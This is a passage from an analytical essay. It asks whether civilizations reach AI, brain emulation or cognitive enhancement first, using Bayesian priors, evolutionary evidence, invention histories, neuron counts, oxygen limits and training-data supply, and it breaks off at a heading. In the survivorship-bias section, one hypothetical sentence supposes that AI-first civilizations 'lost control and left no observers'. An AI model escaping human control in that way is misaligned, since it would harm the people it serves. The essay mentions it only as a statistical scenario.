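More hardware can make such a method easier to find. *Superintelligence 27* summarizes Bostrom's argument that developers with more computing power need less understanding, because they can rely on brute force. Eth gives the example of genetic algorithms, which generate many programs, keep the best and vary them again. But Eth also notes that abundant hardware helps emulation compete with neuromorphic AI, because a hardware shortage would hold back emulation more than neuromorphic AI.

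A computer that can hold trillions of adjustable connections for a copied brain can also hold them for a trained network, even if it was designed only for emulation, perhaps with circuits that behave like neurons. By the time a civilization has enough computing power for emulation, it will almost certainly have enough to run AI. Whether anyone has built AI by then depends on what people have tried and what the civilization allows.

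### How far AI would speed up emulation

Even with very capable AI, a cautious emulation project would probably need at least a year. AI could take over the proofreading and design better experiments, and the computation needed to trace a whole human brain might cost only $0.5 million to $5 million. The remaining work is mostly with tissue, and AI can organize that work better but cannot speed it up much.

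To scan a human brain by expansion microscopy, a laboratory would cut it into about 1.2 million one-cubic-millimetre blocks. Each block would spend around two days going through the gels that enlarge it. Finishing in a year would take roughly 16,000 fast microscopes of a kind nobody yet makes, plus 1,000 to 2,000 workers or equivalent robots. Finishing in three months would take about four times as many of both. Preparing the tissue would still take several weeks, however much equipment the laboratory had.

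AI has solved many famous mathematical problems in the past year, so it would be rash to rule out that a very capable AI might find a quicker method. But proving a theorem doesn't require waiting for cells to mature, as experiments on neurons do. Scanning a living brain would avoid cutting it up, but MRI is far too coarse to show synapses, and the best light microscopes can image only about a millimetre deep. An emulation would need petabytes of data from throughout the brain, and nobody knows how to collect that much without damaging the brain. Simulating the chemistry is more promising, though researchers would still want to check the results on at least one batch of real neurons.

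General AI would therefore help emulation far more than emulation research at its present scale helps AI, but a civilization that wants to reach emulation first can't use general AI to get there. It can use narrow tools like PATHFINDER, but it would be hard to stop at those and not develop general AI.

### What would hold for other civilizations

The need for computing power is the hardest dependency for any civilization to avoid. It applies wherever brains contain a lot of biological detail that isn't needed for thinking, which is probably true of any brain that evolved. A generic emulation would also tend to come before an emulation of a particular individual, since researchers anywhere would find it easier to learn how their species' brains work by studying many individuals than by studying one.

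The proofreading burden is much more specific to humans, because it depends on how many neurons a species has, how tangled they are and how cheaply it can hire workers to trace them. Brain research's small contribution to AI could also be specific to humans, who had huge amounts of text and fast chips to work with instead. The year or so of tissue work depends on how quickly cells grow and how well they survive preparation, and there is no reason to expect alien cells to match human ones.

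Cognitive enhancement avoids most of these dependencies, because embryos grow their own brains and those brains don't run on computers. Breeding doesn't require computers either, and scoring embryos takes very little computing. A desktop computer from the 1980s could calculate a polygenic score from a million variants within minutes, although reading the DNA and estimating each variant's weight would take much more work.

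Successful enhancement can still speed up the arrival of AI. Bostrom expected smarter people to make faster progress in computer science, so that machines would overtake them sooner. Unlike spillover from emulation research, this effect would begin only after the enhanced people had grown up, so they would already be there to influence how AI arrived.

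## What the human case says about other civilizations

Humanity is the only technological civilization anyone has observed, and it is AI-first, or very nearly. This is some evidence that AI-first civilizations are not extremely rare, because if only one in a thousand were AI-first, it would be surprising for the only known civilization to be one. But how much to conclude from a single case depends mostly on what one believed about civilizations beforehand.

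### One observation and a prior

Let *p* be the AI-first share of civilizations that develop emulated minds, enhanced minds or AI. Nobody knows *p*, so the calculation starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each value of *p* is before considering the human case. The chance of observing one AI-first civilization is *p*, so the next step is to multiply the prior at each value of *p* by *p* and rescale the result so that the total probability is one.

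A uniform prior treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Multiplying it by *p* and rescaling gives a density of 2*p*, so the expected share is

∫ *p* × 2*p* d*p* = 2/3,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The chance that most civilizations are AI-first rises from 50% to 75%.

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) applies the same calculation to an imaginary prisoner who knows she was born in Wales but knows nothing about the populations of countries. If she starts with a uniform prior over the Welsh share of the combined population of Wales and the United States, she should assign a 75% probability to Wales having more people. In fact, the United States has about a hundred times as many people as Wales. Her reasoning was correct, but a single observation can easily mislead.

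The uniform prior belongs to a family called Beta distributions. The density of Beta(*a*, *b*) is proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1), and after one AI-first observation the expected share is

(*a* + 1) / (*a* + *b* + 1).

The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), which gives 2/3 again. Beta(0.1, 0.1) gives 1.1/1.2, or about 0.92. It puts about 64% of its probability on shares below 1% or above 99%. Adopting it means assuming that civilizations mostly go the same way, without assuming which way, so a single case is enough to make one direction much more likely.

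| Prior | Assumption about civilizations | Expected AI-first share | Chance that most are AI-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(10, 10) | They split fairly evenly | 0.52 | 59% |
| Beta(1, 1) | Every share is equally likely | 0.67 | 75% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | They tend to go the same way | 0.75 | 82% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | They mostly go the same way | 0.92 | 94% |

The prior largely determines the estimate because *a* and *b* act as counts of imaginary civilizations already observed. Beta(10, 10) represents 20 of them, so humanity is one case among 21 and hardly changes the average. Beta(0.1, 0.1) represents only a fifth of one, so humanity supplies five sixths of the total. The evidence is the same in every row of the table, and it is weak. The human case was certain to be AI-first if all civilizations are, and had an even chance if half are, so observing it favours "all" over "half" by only two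 to one.

Starting from complete ignorance does not give a single answer, because the result depends on how civilizations are divided. The human case gives an expected AI-first share of 2/3 if the categories are AI-first and the rest, but 1/2 if they are AI-first, emulation-first and enhancement-first and every combination of the three shares is treated as equally likely. Doubt about how to classify humanity matters less. Assuming, for illustration, a 5% chance that some other kind of mind will turn out to have come first on Earth, the 2/3 falls to 0.65 and the 0.92 to 0.88.

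*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) presents an argument for bowl-shaped priors from the physicist Edwin Jaynes. In 1968, Jaynes imagined testing whether an unknown chemical dissolves in many beakers of water. Because the beakers are so alike, it should dissolve in nearly all of them or almost none, and it would be remarkable if it dissolved in half. Jaynes's own proposal corresponds to Beta(0.5, 0.5). The paper extends this reasoning to the share of worlds with technologically sophisticated species.

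But civilizations may differ from one another much more than beakers of water do. *What to make of the Earth's curiously intermediate land fraction?* (2026) applies Jaynes's prior to the share of a rocky planet's surface that is land. About 29% of Earth's surface is land, a middling value that the prior makes unlikely. Observers may need both land and sea, in which case Earth isn't a fair test. Still, using the bowl-shaped prior for civilizations assumes that they tend to be alike, and that assumption needs its own defense.

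Estimates of how often life begins have the same weakness. In 2002 Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded that life's early appearance on Earth was strong evidence that life starts easily. According to Brewer and colleagues, Brewer later traced much of this result to a prior that already favoured it. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011) likewise found that the answer depends strongly on the prior. In *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (2015), discovering alien life would be bad news for humanity's own prospects under two priors, but not under a third in which the unknown probabilities rise and fall together. With so little data, it makes sense to look for evidence about the prior itself.

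### The argument from evolution

Estimates of how often civilizations reach AI first should depend partly on how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence. If a blind search can find intelligence easily, engineers anywhere should be able to build AI from scratch, which makes AI-first civilizations more likely. If evolution needed extraordinary luck, designing a mind may be very hard, which would make copying an evolved brain relatively more promising.

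Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both argued from evolution that AI is feasible. Chalmers reasoned that since evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process without foresight, engineers, who can plan and learn from theory, can probably do it too, and before long. Moravec compared AI to flight, which birds had shown to be possible.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish this general argument from a specific plan to rerun evolution on fast computers. They estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer they cite reached 10¹⁶. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether this would save 5 orders of magnitude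 or 25. AI developers have since succeeded without rerunning evolution, so only the general argument still matters.

The weak point of the argument from human evolution is its assumption that evolution did not need extraordinary luck. Suppose human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Everyone who asks how easily it evolves will still live on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain histories contain anyone to observe them. Because of this effect, the mere fact that humans evolved is almost no evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

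In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar, which evolved in bats and dolphins. If sonar were very hard to evolve, Earth would probably have none, and people would still be here to notice its absence, whereas nobody could notice the absence of intelligence.

### Evidence from clever animals

Shulman and Bostrom look for clever animals on other branches of the tree of life, because the selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved in the observers' own ancestors.

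The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses still evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from those of humans about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and one captive crow bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch food. Elephants are another example of intelligence that evolved separately from that of humans. Evolving a crow's abilities from a simple nervous system therefore cannot be exceedingly hard, at least on Earth.

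The evidence doesn't show how hard the first and last steps toward human-level intelligence are. Nervous systems may have evolved only once, and some obscure feature of the common ancestor's neurons might have made all the later progress possible. Octopuses and crows would have inherited that feature just as humans did, so their intelligence doesn't show whether it took enormous luck to evolve. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, which could mean that the last step is hard or that the first species to complete it prevents others from following. Humans have driven many species to extinction, and no other hominins remain.

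### Evidence from timing

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter reached a gloomier conclusion, that most suitable planets probably never produce intelligence and humans are a lucky exception. Humans took most of Earth's habitable period to evolve. Carter saw no reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should be close to the time a star like the Sun allows. If it were much shorter, intelligence should have appeared on Earth long ago, so he concluded that it is probably much longer.

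The same reasoning limits how many lucky steps there can have been. Hanson gives the example of someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, the hardest of which would normally take 100 hours. Nearly every attempt fails. In the rare successes, the hard locks all take about equally long, whether they would normally take 1 hour or 100, and the time left at the end is similar to the time between one hard lock and the next.

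Now let *n* be the number of hard steps, meaning steps that would normally take longer than the whole habitable period. Among the rare planets that complete all of them in time, the share that finish within a fraction *f* of the period is

*f*^*n*.

Humans appeared about four fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period, with roughly 1.1 billion years left. Of the planets that complete every hard step in time, 21% would finish that early if there were seven steps, and only about 1% if there were twenty. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) gives the average finishing point as *n*/(*n* + 1) of the habitable period, where *n* is the number of hard steps, so the average is exactly four fifths when there are four.

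So there were probably not dozens of hard steps, and few can have been recent. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one has occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor. That is encouraging for AI, because engineers don't have to repeat the earlier steps, such as the origin of life or of complex cells.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. They propose that Earth was unsuitable for complex cells, animals and humans until its environment changed, which took geological time. Humans would then have evolved late because suitable conditions arose late, without any need for luck. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation. The proposal undermines Carter's pessimism, but it also removes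 the basis for counting hard steps.

### How the result depends on the theory of observers

All of this assumes a particular way of reasoning about one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person should reason as if chosen at random from all observers in some relevant class. Under the self-indication assumption, a person should also favour theories that imply more such observers.

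Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. A person who knows this learns that they are in one of the first ten rooms. Under self-sampling alone, heads is now 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone is in those rooms after heads but only 1% are after tails. Adding self-indication makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before the person learns their room number, because tails creates 100 times as many people. The two effects cancel, leaving even odds.

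Under self-sampling, evidence from animals and the timing of evolution gives moderate support to the idea that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve. Self-indication favors easy evolution so strongly that even overwhelming evidence against it would barely matter, because easy evolution produces 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with people like us as the hard alternative. That seems too strong. The same principle would make a person certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers if they gave the idea any chance at all. Brewer and colleagues propose a method that avoids this problem and agrees with self-sampling. Under their method, a person can infer from their own existence only that the universe was reasonably likely to contain at least one observer.

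The arrival of AI on Earth, like the sonar in Shulman's comparison, is better evidence than the evolution of humans, because people would still be here to report decades of failure if AI had turned out to be impossibly hard. A learning algorithm that works on Earth would work on a computer anywhere, so every civilization that builds fast enough computers could find the same methods. The data may differ. Modern AI learned largely from what people had written, so if intelligence took great luck to evolve, AI developers on Earth used the products of that luck. But every civilization capable of building computers has had the same luck, and presumably keeps records of some kind.

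### Whether selection biases the order

Humans would have existed whichever of AI, emulation or enhancement was going to come first, so the order is not subject to the selection effect that hides how hard it is for intelligent life to evolve. A subtler bias could still arise if some kinds of civilization have more people than others.

Brewer and colleagues raise this problem for stars. The Sun is a fairly bright, yellow G-type star, although dim red M-type stars are far more common. A random observer is more likely to belong to a civilization with a large population, so we may find ourselves near a yellow star because civilizations there have more individuals, even if life around red stars isn't rare. They don't apply this reasoning to AI, but it is easy to extend.

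A civilization where AI arrives late contains more people who live before it, and it also gives emulation and enhancement more time to arrive first. Suppose that civilizations of other kinds have, on average, *w* times as many people before their transition as AI-first ones do. The chance that a randomly chosen person from before a transition lives in an AI-first civilization is then

*p* / (*p* + *w* × (1 − *p*)).

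When *w* is 1, this equals *p*, and the uniform prior gives the original 2/3. The expected AI-first share rises to 0.73 when *w* is 3 and to 0.79 when *w* is 10. It rises because late-AI civilizations contain a disproportionate share of observers, so finding oneself in an AI-first civilization is slightly stronger evidence that such civilizations are common.

The expected share also depends on the theory of observers. Self-indication favours possibilities with many late-AI civilizations, because those possibilities contain more people. This exactly cancels the correction and returns the expected share to 2/3. Self-sampling also gives 2/3 if the reference class includes only people who witness a transition and civilizations have similar populations at that moment. Brewer and colleagues would object that this class is too narrow for the question.

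If we widen the class of observers to include emulated minds, an emulation-first civilization might contain a million times as many observers as an AI-first one that destroys its makers. Setting *w* to a million gives an expected AI-first share of about 0.96. This resembles the doomsday argument, in which a person's early place among all humans is evidence that there will probably not be vastly more of them. Many philosophers distrust that argument, and even someone who accepts it could instead explain the observation by supposing that emulation-first civilizations are common but seldom create so many minds.

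Humans are also classifying their civilization before its transition is complete, which protects them from survivorship bias. If 80 of 100 civilizations were AI-first, and half of those 80 lost control and left no observers, survivors who later compared histories would find 40 AI-first civilizations and 20 others. They would put the AI-first share at 67% instead of 80%. But because humans are observing this early, they can't yet say whether an AI-first civilization survives.

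### Contingency and convergence in evolution

Whether a bowl-shaped prior is reasonable depends on how alike civilizations are, and biologists have long debated a similar question. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould described the Burgess Shale, a bed of fossils about 500 million years old with many strange body plans, most of which died out. Gould thought no observer could have picked the survivors in advance. He also thought that if evolution could run again from that time, a different set would survive, and nothing like humans would be likely to evolve.

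Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the same fossils, took the opposite view in *Life's Solution* (2003). Unrelated lineages repeatedly evolve similar answers to similar problems, as octopuses and vertebrates did with camera-like eyes, and he concluded that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable once complex life existed. The philosopher Russell Powell takes a position between the two in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020). He argues that complex minds evolved independently in vertebrates, arthropods and molluscs such as the octopus, but he is much less confident that evolution would repeatedly produce a species with a cumulative technological culture.

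If Gould is right, the few technological species that exist may have very different brains, lifespans and societies. The order of their inventions could then vary widely, and a prior like Beta(10, 10) would not be absurd. If Conway Morris is right, other technological species may resemble humans in ways that matter, which makes a bowl-shaped prior more reasonable. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* raises the related possibility that few kinds of species can become space-faring, so those that do are alike even if most life isn't. Powell's position gives less guidance, since similar minds could still build very different cultures.

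None of these views is directly about order. Eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, which is strong evidence that eyes evolve easily but little evidence on whether they must come before, say, hearing. Evolution fixes an order most firmly when a later step needs an earlier one. In Mills and colleagues' account, large changes in the environment make new kinds of life possible one after another, so the sequence could be predictable even if its exact timing is not. Some technologies also depend on earlier ones.

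### Independent invention and the order of technologies

The writer Kevin Kelly argues for convergence in technology in *Progression of the Inevitable*. He says that once the supporting technology exists, someone will take the next step, whoever that turns out to be. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed for the telephone on 14 February 1876. Six teams of physicists, separated by war and secrecy, independently derived the formula for calculating when a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. In a 1974 survey of 1,718 American scientists, 46% said that others had anticipated their work once or twice, and 16% said it had happened at least three times.

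Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that an invention will occur, but weak evidence about order. Bell and Gray, who lived in the same society and had the same telegraphs and batteries, arrived at the telephone at nearly the same time. This shows that the telephone was very likely to be invented in the 1870s, but not that a civilization must invent it before the aeroplane, because neither invention needs the other. Their order depends on how fast each field advances, which depends partly on what people fund. Kelly describes how physicists in Paris invented a transistor within months of the American one, but France chose to fund nuclear power, and the laboratory closed.

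The Old and New Worlds are a better test, because they had almost no contact for more than ten thousand years. People invented agriculture about six times. Hunters in the Amazon and in Southeast Asia both made blowguns with poisoned darts and held them in the same odd way. To compare the order of inventions, Kelly uses the archaeologist John Troeng's catalogue of 53 prehistoric innovations that arose in Africa, western Eurasia, and East Asia with Australia. Of these, 22 also arose in the Americas. Kelly calculated that the order in which the innovations appeared had a correlation of 0.93 across the three Old World regions and 0.85 once the Americas were included.

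These correlations are high, but they still allow reversals. When two rankings correlate at 0.93, typically about one pair of items in eight appears in the opposite order, and at 0.85 about one in six does. The pairs that switch are usually close together in time. Troeng's list covers a huge stretch of prehistory, and stone flakes will come before figurines almost anywhere. AI and emulation may be separated by only decades, so they are more like the pairs that switch.

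Kelly's figures probably also overstate how independent the sequences were. The catalogue leaves out any innovation that did not occur in all three Old World regions. The regions may also have learned from one another. The Conversation's *How a handful of prehistoric geniuses launched humanity's technological revolution* argues that people usually made an important advance once and then spread it. It traces bows from Africa to South Asia by 48,000 years ago, to Europe by 40,000 and to the Americas by 12,000. The first Americans also arrived with fire, stone blades and much else, so even the New World did not start from nothing.

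Some of the remaining agreement exists because some inventions depend on others. Nobody can make an axe before learning to make a blade, or cloth before thread. Kelly adds cases without an obvious reason, such as metalwork always following pottery, although people at Çayönü, in what is now Turkey, hammered natural copper into beads and tools before they had pottery. Smelting, however, needs the kind of heat that potters had learned to produce, so where the rule holds, it probably reflects a dependence too.

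Inferring a sequence from living societies is also risky. Some anthropologists ranked cultural traits from common to rare and treated that scale as the order in which societies acquire them. *Historical Inferences from Guttman Scales* disputes this reading, using the history of 24 traits in 40 Mexican communities. A trait that arrived late can still be common if it spread quickly.

People in the Americas also had the wheel without putting it to its most important use. Archaeologists have found wheeled toys there from before Europeans arrived, but no carts, potter's wheels or rotating millstones. The Maya had writing, cities and detailed astronomy without using wheels for work, while in Mesopotamia wheeled vehicles and writing appeared within a few centuries of each other. A civilization might similarly know how to emulate a brain but never become emulation-first, because it gave emulated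 minds no influence.

Technological dependence only partly determines the order in which a civilization develops AI, brain emulation and cognitive enhancement. Emulation needs more computing power than AI, but enhancement through breeding needs no computers. The human case is therefore a better guide to whether AI comes before emulation than to whether it comes before enhancement. Humans never completed a breeding programme because of how their societies developed, rather than because breeding depended on another technology.

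## Conditions that could reverse the order

A civilization might have reached enhancement or emulation first if it differed from humans in one of several respects. Humans take decades to grow up, have large brains inside opaque skulls, live on a planet where fire burns easily, wrote down a great deal before they built computers, and did not hold AI back once it began to work. Some differences would matter much more than others, and a few would help one route only by blocking the rest.

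### Large broods and short generations

A human IVF cycle yields about five embryos. A species that laid thousands of eggs outside the body, as octopuses do, could choose among far more and would need no surgery to collect them. The best of 10,000 draws from a bell curve is expected to lie 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten. With Shulman and Bostrom's spread of 7.5 IQ points among siblings, selecting the best of 10,000 embryos instead of the best of ten would raise the gain in one generation from about 11.5 points to 28.9, which is only two and a half times the gain from a thousand times as many embryos. With a predictor that captures 19% of the variation, the best of 10,000 would gain about 18 points.

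These figures come from humans, and siblings in an alien species might differ from one another much more or much less than human siblings do. The formula also depends on the far tail of the bell curve, where it is least reliable.

Generation time matters more, because gains can add up from one generation to the next. Suppose a civilization wants to raise its average by 45 points on the human scale. If the gains did not shrink from one generation to the next, it would need:

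| Candidates per couple | Length of a generation | Generations needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 years | 4 | 100 years |
| 10,000 | 25 years | 2 | 50 years |
| 10 | 2 years | 4 | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 2 | 4 years |

Short generations would speed up ordinary breeding by the same factor, so ten generations would take 20 years instead of 250. Humans have had hundreds of generations since they began to farm, so lack of time isn't what stopped them from breeding themselves. But a 250-year programme needs many successive governments to support it, while one determined ruler could complete a 20-year programme.

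Experiments on guppies show how quickly brains can respond to selection. Swedish researchers bred some lines for large brains relative to their bodies and others for small ones. The lines differed in relative brain size by 9% after two generations, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*. By the fifth generation they differed by 15.4%, and by 11.9% in number of neurons, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*.

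It is less clear whether the large-brained fish were cleverer. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues found that large-brained females did better in a learning task, and *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013) defends their finding against two critics who doubted that brain size was the reason. In a later test, where the rewarded choice kept switching, brain size did not predict which learning strategy a fish used. A civilization that bred for brain size could therefore make fast progress on the wrong trait. It would do better to select for performance on tests of the abilities it wanted.

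It is also doubtful that a species with very short generations would build a civilization. However, octopuses show that an animal can have a large nervous system and a short life. *Alternative Animal Models of Aging Research* gives lifespans of 1 to 2 years for shallow-water octopuses and 7 to 10 for some cold-water and deep-sea ones, all of which die after a single brood. A short life may also favour quick learning. In a simulation in *Need for speed* (Liedtke and Fromhage, 2019), short-lived animals evolved better learning when they had to learn to reach certain foods, because they had so little time to benefit from those foods.

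But a civilization needs shared knowledge as well as clever individuals. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) compared 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. Species in shallow water and on the seafloor had larger brains, but sociable species did not. Most cephalopods live short, solitary lives and have little chance to learn from one another. The paper tested a mathematical model in which brains can grow large through individual learning alone, but only a narrow set of conditions leads to the extreme reliance on shared knowledge seen in humans. Larger brains tend to go with longer lives in mammals, birds and amphibians, although a recent analysis of whales and dolphins found the opposite.

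The animals easiest to breed may be among the least likely to have schools, archives or breeding programmes. But a generation lasts only until an individual reproduces, so a species could have its young at two and live to eighty, with plenty of time to teach and study. Breeders would then have to judge ability very early, and the enhanced young would still need years to learn any science. Such a species is possible, but nothing on Earth suggests it would be common.

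### Smaller and more accessible brains

Emulation becomes easier if intelligence takes fewer neurons. In 2016, Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported about 2.2 billion neurons in a raven's brain and 3.1 billion in a macaw's. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* (Carls-Diamante, 2022) reports about 500 million neurons in an octopus, with 350 million in the arms and 45 to 50 million in the central brain. Most of the rest are in the lobes that process vision.

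Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Applying $100 to every species gives:

| Nervous system | Neurons | Cost at $100 per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 86 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Macaw brain | 3.1 billion | $310 billion |
| Raven brain | 2.2 billion | $220 billion |
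| Octopus, whole nervous system | 500 million | $50 billion |
| Octopus, central brain only | 45 to 50 million | about $5 billion |

The dollar figures are very rough, and Schons's estimate for a human connectome is far lower, at $100 billion. The ratios are more useful. If cost is proportional to the number of neurons, a raven-sized brain is about 39 times cheaper to map than a human one. Imaging alone would be about 85 times cheaper, because bird neurons are tightly packed and a raven's brain weighs only around 14 grams.

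The running costs could matter even more. Suppose a brain with as many neurons as a raven's, and as many synapses per neuron as a human's, could support human-level thought. One emulation would then need roughly 250 to 1,000 high-end chips instead of 10,000 to 40,000. At $2 per chip per hour and five times normal speed, an hour of thought would cost $100 to $400, which is close to the $200 assumed earlier for a human professional. The first emulations could compete for work without waiting for computing to get cheaper.

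A small brain helps emulation to catch up with AI mainly because there is less to scan and trace. If a brain can think as well as ours with a fortieth of the neurons, then thinking probably takes less computation than we would estimate from human brains. An AI could then run on a smaller computer too, so computing would not favour emulation.

An accessible brain would help with the harder problem of learning how neurons behave. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend studying this in small animals first, because nobody can record every neuron in a large living brain. A species with a transparent brain could skip that step and study its own brains.

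*Danionella cerebrum*, a fish about a centimetre long, has such a brain. Its skull stays transparent throughout its life, so researchers can watch its adult brain at work without surgery, as *Numerical discrimination in Danionella* describes. But that brain has a volume of only 0.6 cubic millimetres and about 650,000 neurons, according to *A comparative analysis of Danionella cerebrum and zebrafish*. The best light microscopes can image only about a millimetre into brain tissue, so a brain would have to be a sheet no more than two millimetres thick for them to reach every neuron from one side or the other. A human brain in that form would cover 6,000 square centimetres, about the area of a small table, and a raven's would cover about 70, roughly the area of a palm.

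Two other features, both found in octopuses, could make a nervous system easier to copy. The first is that its parts are only loosely connected. Carls-Diamante reports that only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect the octopus's brain, optic lobes and arms, and that a severed arm can go on grasping for up to three hours. Engineers could emulate one part and compare it with the living original before moving on to the next. The second is that many of its cells are alike. *Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe* (Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a learning centre with 22 million small cells of one kind, each with a single input that strengthens with use. These cells make up nearly half of the central brain. If they all follow the same update rules, researchers would have far fewer rules to work out than in a brain with thousands of cell types. But the centre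 also contains about 400,000 inhibitory cells that vary in shape and combine many inputs.

These counts don't show that a human-level mind can fit into a smaller brain. Ravens, macaws and octopuses solve some difficult problems, but they have no science, and nobody knows how many more neurons they would need for it. Elephants have an estimated 257 billion neurons, three times as many as humans, and no technology, so neuron count alone is weak evidence of what a brain can do. It also leaves out the number of synapses and the variety of chemical signals, either of which could make a small brain hard to copy.

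### Worlds without fire or advanced electronics

AI and emulation both need computers, computers need refined metals, and on Earth refined metals came from fire. Balbi and Frank (2023), in *The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres*, point out that fire needs more oxygen than animals do. In experiments with paper, nothing burned below about 16% oxygen, ignition was unlikely below 18.5%, and it was certain only above 20%. Earth's air contains 21%. Animals the size of the smallest mammals probably need about 12%. A planet with 14% oxygen could therefore have large animals, and perhaps intelligent ones, but no fire. Earth may have gone without fire for tens of millions of years, around 180 to 200 million years ago.

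Balbi and Frank take 18% oxygen as the practical minimum for a civilization that could build something like a radio telescope. They consider other sources of heat, including focused starlight, geothermal energy and natural nuclear reactions, but think burning plants is far easier to master because the fuel is portable and grows almost everywhere. This is a good argument that technology would develop more slowly without fire, but a weaker argument that it couldn't develop at all. People hammered natural copper before they could smelt it. A fireless species could hammer copper into a curved mirror and use sunlight to melt more, though it would need many further advances to manufacture computer chips.

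Oceans might be a bigger obstacle, because they seem to be common. *Dependence of Biological Activity on the Surface Water Fraction of Planets* (2018) estimates from a simple model that about 40% of worlds have no surface water, 50% have no land and only 10% have both. In *A Bayesian Analysis of Technological Intelligence in Land and Oceans*, Lingam, Balbi and Mahajan (2023) also put the share of suitable rocky planets with both at no more than about 10%, and they count the many icy moons with oceans under their surfaces as further ocean habitats. They calculate that if technological species arose as readily in oceans as on land, the odds of finding ourselves on land would be between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand. They infer that something probably makes technology rarer in oceans. For example, it might arise there less often, or oceans might stay suitable for less time.

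Lingam and colleagues are concerned with technology that astronomers could detect, but selective breeding leaves no such trace. An intelligent sea species could keep track of its most able members and breed from them for thousands of years without metalworking or electricity. Many sea animals also have enormous broods. By the definition used here, such a species would be enhancement-first if its bred members came to steer its future. It would still need language, long-lived institutions and some way to keep records, so its existence is far from certain. But fireless worlds are the clearest case in which enhancement would come first, because neither AI nor brain emulation could be built there.

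A civilization might also have metals and simple electronics, but its chips might stop improving before they become cheap and powerful. It might then be able to run AI but never emulations, because an emulation probably needs hundreds of times as much computing power as an equally capable AI.

Enhancement would benefit most from such a plateau. A desktop computer from the 1980s could calculate polygenic scores, so a civilization stuck at that level might practise embryo selection for centuries. Its methods of reading DNA would be slower and more expensive than today's, but it could spread the cost over a very long time, or fall back on selective breeding if the cost was too high.

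### Too little text to train on

Almost everything that slows AI also slows emulation. A shortage of training data is an exception, because emulation needs images of brains and recordings of neurons, not written text.

Even humanity may not have enough text for its current methods of training AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast in *Will we run out of data?* that, if trends continued, developers would be training models on roughly the whole stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. They suggest that progress could continue through synthetic data, learning from fields where data is plentiful, and methods that learn more from each example. A species that wrote little would reach the same limit sooner, with less capable AI systems to help overcome it.

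One recent experiment indicates how much text is enough. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a language model on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931, and an otherwise identical model on modern web text. The model trained on older text was weaker on average, but about half the gap disappeared when they removed questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered, and the two models did similarly well on basic language and arithmetic. Some of the remaining gap probably came from poor scanning. In a separate test, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions.

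Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. This suggests that a civilization doesn't need an internet to train a useful AI, and that a few centuries of printing in a handful of languages might be enough. One reason for caution is that some later text leaked into the data for an existing model trained on historical text, so it knew a little about the Second World War. Its developers also used modern AI systems to train it for conversation, which the first civilization to try this could not do. And they already knew which methods work, whereas people with only the older text might have given up on language models before making one large enough to be impressive.

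A species that hardly writes could train an AI on recorded speech instead. Humans speak roughly 16,000 words a day, so a million volunteers wearing recorders would produce a trillion words in about two months. Most of it would be small talk, which would teach an AI less than a library would. But any civilization that can make computer chips must have some way to pass on chemistry and engineering, and it could record those lessons too. An AI can also learn some subjects without examples from its makers. AlphaGo Zero became the strongest Go player in the world by playing against itself.

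A lack of text might therefore delay AI by years or perhaps a few decades. Whether emulation could arrive first depends on how close it already was. On Earth, Schons's optimistic date for a first human emulation is more than 20 years away and the pessimistic one about 70, so the delay would have to last a few decades. In a species with small, accessible brains, a much shorter delay might be enough.

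### Choosing the order

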